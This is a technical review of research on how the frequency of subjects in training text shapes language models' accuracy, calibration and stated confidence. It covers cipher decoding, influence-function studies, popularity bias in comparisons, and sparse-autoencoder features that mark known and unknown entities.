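The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second is how probable the candidate is as text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, only one answer fits, and its probability as text makes no difference. A model that applies the cipher imperfectly has several candidates left. Suppose "a bridge of their owl" fits the coded letters ten times as well as "a bridge of their own", but the second phrase is a thousand times as probable in English. The model should then give "own" a hundred times the probability of "owl". GPT-4 did write "own" when the correct answer was "owl". When the researchers changed one word in each sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, both models produced the more likely word more often than the correct one.

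The worse a model is at a task, the more it should fall back on probable text. GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher with a shift of 10, and it sometimes answered with a famous quotation instead, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. This fits the same account, because the model is given the input and has to choose only the output.

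In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2, strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings gave no evidence for one shift over another, but each model favoured some. The Gemma model with four billion parameters strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect the fame of Caesar's cipher. The Llama model's preferences were more spread out, so a shift's frequency in general web text can't be the only influence.

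McCoy and colleagues also separated the frequency of a number from its size. They asked the models to count the letters or words in a list, and compared lists whose length was a common number with lists one or two items longer or shorter. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. This doesn't show that the models counted those lists better, because a model that loses count and guesses a common number will often be right when the true number is common. GPT-4, for example, answered "30" both for a list of 30 letters and for a list of 29. Similar guessing could explain some of GPT-J's success with common numbers, if the answers to those problems were common too.

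### Procedures or remembered answers

Frequency could affect accuracy because a model has stored the answers to common problems, or because it has had more practice with common procedures. The two explanations make different predictions. Under the second, a model that had learned a general procedure for multiplication should multiply by 23 as accurately as by 24, but it might still fail at a rare procedure, such as decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 2.

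Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which documents two models drew on. The models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, belong to the Command R series from the company Cohere. In principle, one could measure a document's influence by training the model again without it, but that would be far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the effect with influence functions:

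influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on document x, and f is the log-probability of its answer. H describes how the slope of the total error changes as the parameters change. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the parameters would move if the document counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

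For each model, the researchers ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
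|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that gave the result of a step but ranked below the top 500. The top 100 documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from question to question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

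The five million documents are only a small sample of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions. A more important limit for the dispute over frequency is that they chose only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate. That threshold would have excluded GPT-J's multiplication, where the gap was largest, and included its addition, where the gap was much smaller. Both sets of results could therefore be right if models use a general procedure where they have mastered one and depend more on familiar cases where they haven't. Ruis and colleagues don't deny that reasoning can depend on the statistics of the training text.

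*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also tested the value of procedures, by training models on abstract, structured data before the usual text, code or mathematics. This improved what the models learned afterwards. Abstract data contains no answers to ordinary questions, so the benefit must have come from something more general.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, reached a similar conclusion to Ruis and colleagues with much weaker evidence. They collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair occurred together in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. From these counts they calculated the probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase. They measured the rank correlation between these probabilities and the models' own, and counted a high correlation as memorisation.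 The correlation was above 0.35 for TriviaQA and not significant for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning relies on generalisation. But the Pythia models solved less than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the result is mostly about how they fail. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model that wrote nonsense would count as generalising well.

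In their translation results, the larger models translated better from languages whose phrase pairs were more common in the Pile, but the models' probabilities did not correlate significantly with the phrase counts. Frequency can apparently improve performance without making a model reproduce the frequencies of its training text, perhaps by providing more examples to learn from. Better performance on common problems than on rare ones is therefore not enough to show that a model remembers the answers.

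### What changed with reasoning models

In the results above, GPT-J, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more or less at once. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on an early reasoning model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1, which did about equally well on both versions in five pairs of tasks, including ciphers, acronyms and sorting. But its high accuracy left little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tests harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the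 decoded sentence was improbable, but not when it was highly probable.

Output probability still had a large effect on o1, whose accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how probable the correct sentence was. The rare task of forming acronyms from second letters was also still harder for o1 than forming them from first letters. Its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% versus 100%), but it used far more tokens before answering.

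In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) varied both the shift and the type of text. These are the results for decoding by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, though here it wrote out the letter substitutions. Each figure is based on 25 texts.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
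| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o did better with the common shift only when the answer was in English. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorised the coded forms of some English words. It could also have been correcting its mistakes by choosing real words, as GPT-4 seems to have done, although that alone wouldn't explain why it did better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 9. GPT-4o could write out the procedure correctly, but its own answers were often wrong. When the researchers asked for a table of letter substitutions, every valid table it produced was correct, and when they asked for a program, every program decoded the text correctly.

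Two open reasoning models also had trouble with improbable answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often flagged its decoding of nonsense words as a possible mistake because the result wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 flagged its decoding of the one nonsense text that Musawi and Lu gave it for the same reason. It eventually decoded the text correctly, but failed in all five attempts to encode it.

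Better instructions can partly make up for a model's lack of practice with a rare version of a task. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a general strategy for a task and then follows it. On shift ciphers, the strategies helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini at its low reasoning setting. If a written reminder is enough to improve the answer, the model could already carry out the steps but wasn't doing so reliably.

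Two-digit arithmetic has become too easy to reveal much about the effect of frequency. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower accuracy on four- and six-digit numbers. A test like that of Razeghi and colleagues would now need longer numbers, most of which are rare.

Programming offers harder tasks that differ clearly in frequency. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has 80 problems in each of five obscure programming languages. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as each of these languages. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), leading coding agents cope with such languages by writing programs that generate other programs. A model that can turn a rare task into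 a common one may succeed at problems that look unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity would be a poor reason to expect it to fail.

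## How confidence changes with frequency

A model's confidence usually falls as subjects become rarer, but by much less than its accuracy, which makes confidence less useful for deciding which answers to check. Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* that confidence fell even for single rare tokens in two models that write by filling in masked text.

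### Films, songs and basketball players

In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5 to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. After removing unusable answers and ambiguous names, they had 8,184 questions about films, 852 about songs and 13,136 about players.

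They measured the popularity of the question's subject, and of the correct answer, by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For co-occurrence, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. Their measure of confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens:

c = (1/T) Σ P(gᵢ | g₁ … gᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and gᵢ is the i-th token. This average can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a director's name has four tokens, and the model gives the first token a probability of 40% and each of the other three 99%, because the rest of a name is easy to predict from its beginning. The average is 84%, but the probability of the whole name is the product of the four probabilities, or 39%. Some of the overconfidence in this study may therefore come from the formula.

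The table gives five of the nine combinations of model and question type. The last four columns are rank correlations.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Subject's popularity with accuracy | Subject's popularity with confidence | Co-occurrence with accuracy | Co-occurrence with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 98.8% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
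| Films, Qwen2 | 42.9% | 82.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Songs, Llama 3 | 39.0% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Players, GPT-3.5 | 34.9% | 79.1% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Players, Qwen2 | 9.9% | 74.8% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

For films and songs, all three models' confidence followed co-occurrence more closely than the subject's popularity. This suggests that their confidence depended on the link between the title and the name as well as on the title's fame. However, a count of articles may be a finer measure of fame than a count of language editions. For players, all three models' confidence followed the player's popularity more closely than co-occurrence.

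The models' wrong answers tended to be more popular than the correct ones but to appear with the subject in fewer articles. Llama 3 and Qwen2 often gave a well-known city as the birthplace of an unfamiliar player. Such a guess is more likely to be right if the player was born in a well-known city, which would explain why these models' accuracy rose with the popularity of the correct city (correlations of 0.29 and 0.35). Their confidence hardly rose with it (0.06 and 0.08).

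*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same preference in multiple-choice questions. When the correct choice was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Across the test, average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% whether the chosen option was obscure or popular, even though accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for popular ones. Since 3% is far below what guessing would normally give, the popular options in this test must nearly always have been wrong, so the result doesn't show how often popular answers are wrong in ordinary use.

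### Testing the case for overconfidence from familiarity

In seven of the nine combinations, the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. The two exceptions were Qwen2 on films and Qwen2 on songs. Ni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models may become overconfident just because a question is familiar.

But a perfectly calibrated model can show the same difference without familiarity making it overconfident. Suppose again that a model gets 80% of questions about famous people right and 20% of those about obscure people, and that its confidence is 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. Its confidence has a correlation of 1 with fame, but its correctness has a correlation of only 0.6, because some answers about famous people are wrong and some about obscure people are right.

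The difference arises because each answer scores either 0 or 1, while confidence can take any value in between. If a share p of the answers are right, and no two subjects are equally popular, the highest possible rank correlation between popularity and correctness is

ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p))

The maximum possible correlation with accuracy is 0.87 when half the answers are right, but only 0.39 for GPT-3.5 on films, where nearly all are right. GPT-3.5's accuracy correlation of 0.13 on films is about 35% of that maximum, while its confidence correlation is 0.21 out of a possible 1. After each accuracy correlation is divided by its maximum, the confidence correlation is larger in only four of the nine combinations, and in one of those by just 0.002. The adjustment is rough, but it is enough to show that the unadjusted count of seven out of nine is not good evidence that familiarity causes overconfidence.

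Qwen2's results on basketball players are better evidence. Its accuracy had almost no relation to the player's popularity, even after the adjustment (0.03), but its confidence still rose slightly with popularity (0.15). The familiarity hypothesis predicts this pattern, though the effect is weak and appears in only one combination.

The correlations above combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether a model is more confident in its wrong answers when the subject is familiar. A more direct test would measure this using only wrong answers.

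### Why overconfidence shrinks as confidence rises

Ni and colleagues also found that confidence was higher for more popular subjects, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller. This happens when accuracy rises faster than confidence. In the following invented example, the model gives the same confidence to every answer in a group of 100.

| | Rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
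| Accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 50 points | 10 points |
| Wrong answers | 80, each at 70% | 20, each at 90% |

Confidence rises by 20 points and accuracy by 60 from rare to common subjects, so overconfidence falls by 40. The model gives fewer wrong answers about common subjects but is more confident in each of them. A user who checks only answers below 80% confidence would catch every error about rare subjects and none about common ones.

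GPT-3.5's averages follow nearly the same pattern. Its confidence was 20 points higher on films, the most popular subjects, than on basketball players, the least popular. Its accuracy was 60 points higher, so its overconfidence was 4 points on films, compared with 44 on basketball players. The question sets also cover different kinds of facts, so popularity may not be the only cause.

Sometimes confidence hardly changes with rarity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products that models recommended to Amazon customers were in the catalogue. When customers wanted less popular products, the share of recommended products in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model, but average stated confidence was essentially unchanged.

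Similarly, people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, in their preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across all questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

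The LifeEval test varies the difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that this prediction is within a certain number of years. US life tables provide the true probability. The models were overconfident when predictions had to be within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%. They were underconfident when predictions had to be within 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% against a true probability of 92.0%.

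The researchers measured the strength of the effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence didn't rise with difficulty. A slope of 1 would result if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell by as much as difficulty rose.

| Model | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.33 |
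| GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 1.00 |

The effect was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models, with an average slope of 0.17, than in the other six, with an average of 0.73. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found more overconfidence on hard tasks than on standard ones in all twelve models it tested. Its GPT model went from 11 points of overconfidence to 37, and its Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence.

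Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This could happen even if models had no special tendency to trust familiar subjects. LifeEval's questions varied in difficulty but not in familiarity, because each was about an unnamed person. Since questions about rare facts are usually hard, the statistical explanation could also account for the shrinking gap that Ni and colleagues found. It doesn't rule out a familiarity cue, though, because the cue could be one reason confidence is noisy.

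### Errors hidden in the average

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that seems well calibrated overall is also well calibrated for particular groups. It used about 10,000 facts each on people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of music, all taken from YAGO, a public database. It measured confidence by output consistency, scoring how far a model's repeated answers contradicted its first.

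Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, seemed well calibrated on birth years across all the people in the test, but it was better calibrated for people whose Wikipedia pages had many links from other pages than for those with few. Calibration varied more by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

Errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers about famous people, of which 85 are right, and to 100 answers about obscure people, of which 35 are right. Overall, 60% are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence, but it is off by 25 points in each group. The expected squared error of confidence separates these problems:

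total error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss comes from differences between confidence and overall accuracy, and is zero in this example. Grouping loss comes from differences in accuracy between answers with the same confidence, and here it is 0.25², or 0.0625. Irreducible loss remains even when confidence equals the true probability for every question, because each answer is still either right or wrong.

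When Chen and colleagues combined the three kinds of facts, they found that among answers with similar confidence, those about popular subjects tended to be right more often. The opposite would have happened if familiarity had added unjustified confidence. For these facts, confidence seems to have responded too little to popularity. But a famous person's birth year is usually well documented too, so the test provides little evidence on questions like the one about Newton's grandmother, where the subject is famous but the fact is rare.

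Calibration also depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On birth years, Mistral-7B's calibration loss was 0.013 when they measured output consistency and 1.39 when they asked the model for a probability. Their scores add the squared errors for the right and wrong outcomes, so these losses correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 8 and 83 percentage points. A model's output consistency can therefore be fairly well calibrated even when its stated confidence is far too high.

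### The same fact with a famous or an obscure name

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared token-probability confidence with stated confidence on 1,513 pairs of celebrities and their parents. Each pair gave two questions, one asking who the celebrity's mother or father was and the other asking who a child of that parent was. Both questions concern the same fact, so the two names appear together in the training text equally often whichever question is asked. But the first question names someone famous, and the second usually names someone much less well known.

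The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 Instruct, asking each to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer. Readers can use the published figures to examine right and wrong answers separately.

| Model | Name in the question | Accuracy | "Certain" when right | "Certain" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Celebrity | 57.8% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | Parent | 13.2% | 94% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Celebrity | 54.8% | 75% | 49% |
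| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent | 15.4% | 90% | 31% |

When the models were wrong, they said they were certain more often if the question named the celebrity, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a correlation across all answers. But the models were not relying only on the name, because in every row they said "certain" more often when they were right. The percentages imply an AUROC of about 0.58 and 0.63 for questions that named celebrities and about 0.79 and 0.80 for questions that named parents, so the models' stated certainty was a better guide to which answers were right when the name was less familiar.

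The comparison has weaknesses. Training text describes a parent in relation to a famous child more often than the reverse, so the models may fail for different reasons in the two directions. A wrong answer about a celebrity's mother might be a stepmother's name, which is a plausible error. Both models are also old versions of GPT-3.5.

Token probabilities can't settle the question here, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain" for each direction. For questions that named the parent, the best cut-off marked 86% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers and 93% of GPT-3.5's as uncertain. Before applying any cut-off, the researchers found a rank correlation of between 0.13 and 0.38 between token-probability confidence and stated confidence, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

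From this experiment, Ni and colleagues concluded that models judge their own knowledge better on rare questions, but in the later study of films, songs and players they concluded the opposite. Both conclusions rely on "alignment", a measure of how closely confidence matches correctness, which depends heavily on accuracy. In the later study, a model that was always 90% confident would score 0.9 for each right answer and 0.1 for each wrong one. Its alignment would be higher on popular subjects, where models are more accurate, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier study, calling every answer uncertain would have given GPT-3.5 87% alignment on questions that named parents, compared with 68% for the model's own statements. Alignment alone therefore supports neither conclusion, though the AUROC figures support the earlier one for stated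 confidence.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

A model may learn when to state a confidence of "0.9" from text about the question's subject, or from text in which people express confidence about other things. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to separate these sources in models with public training data. They used three OLMo models, a version of Llama 3.1, and earlier training checkpoints of these models.

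Each model answered questions from five sets, including TriviaQA and PopQA, and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. For each exchange, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply. They scored each document by

ψ = ∇L(d) · ∇L(x) / (‖∇L(d)‖ ‖∇L(x)‖)

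where d is the document, x is the whole exchange and L is the model's prediction error. The gradient ∇L shows how the error changes as the parameters change, in this case the parameters that represent input tokens. A high score means that training on the document would change them in much the same direction as training on the exchange.

The researchers then compared every document about the content with every document about confidence. They divided the number of comparisons in which the content document scored higher by the number in which the confidence document did. A ratio above 1 means the content documents usually had more influence.

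| Model | Pretraining text | Later training text | Both | Comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that the 13-billion-parameter model may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on the content. They also conclude that larger models don't rely more on content, though they tested only one model of that size. Later stages of training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but rarely moved it across 1.

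These results are weaker evidence about the source of confidence than they seem. When the researchers left the model's stated probability out of the exchange, the ratios hardly changed (0.78 to 0.75, 1.42 to 1.41 and 1.16 to 1.17). They regard this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the scores mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request, and so reveal little about why a model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.6. The search also matched words instead of meaning, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that scores for single documents are noisy.

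Even a high ratio would not show that a model was assessing its own knowledge. An article about Newton's work on optics could count as content for the question about his grandmother because both mention Newton. Influence from that article would fit the familiarity hypothesis just as well.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that stated confidence is more than imitation. They changed a model's activations and blocked the flow of information between tokens, and found that the model gathers information from its answer and stores it just after the answer, before writing its confidence. This information accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain. They interpret it as an evaluation of the answer's quality, but it could also include how familiar the answer seems, since a well-known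 name and a correct one may produce similar activations.

### How easily context changes an answer

Another sign of confidence is how firmly a model keeps to an answer when its prompt contains a different one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured this in the open Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. For each of 122 kinds of fact, they asked about real and invented subjects after statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz." They defined the susceptibility of a question as

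χ = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the model's answers across all the contexts, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the context is known. Suppose half the contexts give Ljubljana as the capital and half give Oz. A model that always repeats the context is equally likely to give either answer, but the context determines which, so χ is one bit. A model that always answers Ljubljana has a χ of 0.

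In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model didn't show it. Du and colleagues also counted how often each real subject appeared within 50 words of the correct answer in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and found a rank correlation of −0.23 between this count and susceptibility. Context seldom had a large effect on answers about common subject-answer pairs, but its effect for rare pairs ranged from small to large.

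A correlation of −0.23 is weak, and a model can resist context and still be wrong. One that had learned a common misconception well would also have low susceptibility. Jiang and colleagues studied how models respond to hints after a wrong answer and found no consistent pattern with popularity.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied the familiarity of the context instead. They tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on true statements, for example that the city of Surat is in India. Before each one, they gave the model 100 statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

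The researchers measured the share of true statements that a model had accepted before but no longer called true. For statements about cities, the median share across models was 27% after fiction and 51% or 53% after invented names, depending on how the researchers made up the names. For word definitions, it was 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after invented names.

Unfamiliar context was more disruptive, but this doesn't show that models hold familiar beliefs more firmly, because the true statements were the same in each condition. The nonsense may also have prompted some models to choose "neither true nor false", which counted as abandoning the belief. The study's closest test of whether familiar beliefs are firmer is an exploratory analysis of the statements that models abandoned. For 15 of the 21 models, these included statements about rare or obscure concepts, such as nard, a plant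 used in perfume.

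## How a model registers that an entity is familiar

The familiarity of a name can affect a model's confidence only if the model distinguishes names that appear often in its training data from names that appear rarely or never. Researchers have found signs of this distinction in models' answers and internal activations. In some models, changing the activations turned refusals into invented answers, or invented answers into refusals.

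### What models consider popular

Mozafari and colleagues, who counted names in OLMo 3's training text, also asked two OLMo models how popular the same 2,000 entities were. In one test, the model rated each entity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, three times for each pair, and the researchers used the majority choices to rank the entities. The table gives the rank correlations between these popularity judgments and how often the names occur in the training text.

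| | All entities | Rare entities | Common entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, 7 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Choices, 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Ratings, 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Choices, 32 billion | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The published correlations don't test this, because none of them compares the judgements with page views. They do show that the larger model's choices correlate more strongly with exposure than page views do. The model must therefore have retained some information about how often these names appeared in its training text, although the correlation of 0.31 for rare entities means it ranks those only roughly.

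Older models show a similar link. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) removed names from sentences and measured the probability that BERT, BART and a Llama model assigned to each missing name. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.88 with the number of Google results for the name.

### Choosing the more common name

Any information a model has retained about how often entities appear in its training text is useful for answering questions about popularity. It is less useful for a question such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times as large, but the training text of the OLMo 2 models mentions France about three times as often.

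Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to answer such questions. They trained models with 163 million parameters on text from OLMo 2's training data, mixed with varying amounts of correctly completed comparisons. At many points during training, they fitted a formula to the model's choices:

P(first entity) = σ(w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂) + b)

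Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times each name had appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values (such as the countries' areas), and b is a preference for whichever entity comes first or last in the question. σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

The influence of frequency peaked early, after 200 training steps, and had faded by step 1,000. The models then usually went through a period of favouring one position in the question. Only models whose training text contained at least 0.1% completed comparisons learned to choose the correct answer.

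Chan and colleagues also selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for common names became much weaker, which is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause it. But as they acknowledge, selecting text by country also changes what the text is about.

The same preference appeared in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained only on ordinary text. The researchers tested 18 versions of the task, half asking for the larger value and half for the smaller. At the earliest public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. The model was producing the more common name regardless of the question, so it had probably not yet learned that well-known countries tend to be large.

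Some of this influence lasts. In Chan's small models, accuracy remained higher late in training when the correct answer was the more common name. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in ten fully trained open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They asked the models to make ten kinds of comparison, such as which of two rivers was longer or which of two buildings was taller. Famous things often are larger, so the researchers built a balanced set of questions in which the more popular entity had the higher value exactly half the time. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the more popular entity had the higher value as when it had the lower one.

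The order of the two names had a larger effect than fame did. The errors also did not come mainly from lack of knowledge. When Lehmann and colleagues separately asked the models for the numbers, such as the length of each river, comparing those numbers gave more correct answers than the models' direct choices did. The larger models used their own numbers more when choosing, and all the models did so when they wrote out their reasoning. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* gives a multiple-choice example, in which DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

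### Features for known and unknown names

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Here x is the list of numbers, dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, aⱼ is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so nearly all the aⱼ are zero for any given token. The directions are usually called features, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, which researchers identify by reading the text that activates them.

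Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for signs of recognition in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They first asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and as unknown if every answer was wrong, and discarded the rest.

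They then gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

For example, a feature that was active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. To find a feature that worked for all four kinds of entity, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds and chose the top one.

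In the smaller model, separation scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around the ninth, so recognition is clearest in the middle of the network. The best "known" feature was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active for an invented player named Wilson Brown, a song called "Turquoise Submarine", and the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

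To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer because it lacks information. They did this by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, from the end of the entity's name onwards. When they added the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the "known" feature on a question about Wilson Brown that the model would otherwise have declined, it invented an answer. Across all the questions about unknown entities, however, the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

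The added directions were about twice as large as the activations. Steering at that strength shows that a feature can control refusal, but not how much it does so in normal use. The researchers got better evidence about normal use from a second test, in which they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write anything in the "unknown" direction. Refusals became much rarer.

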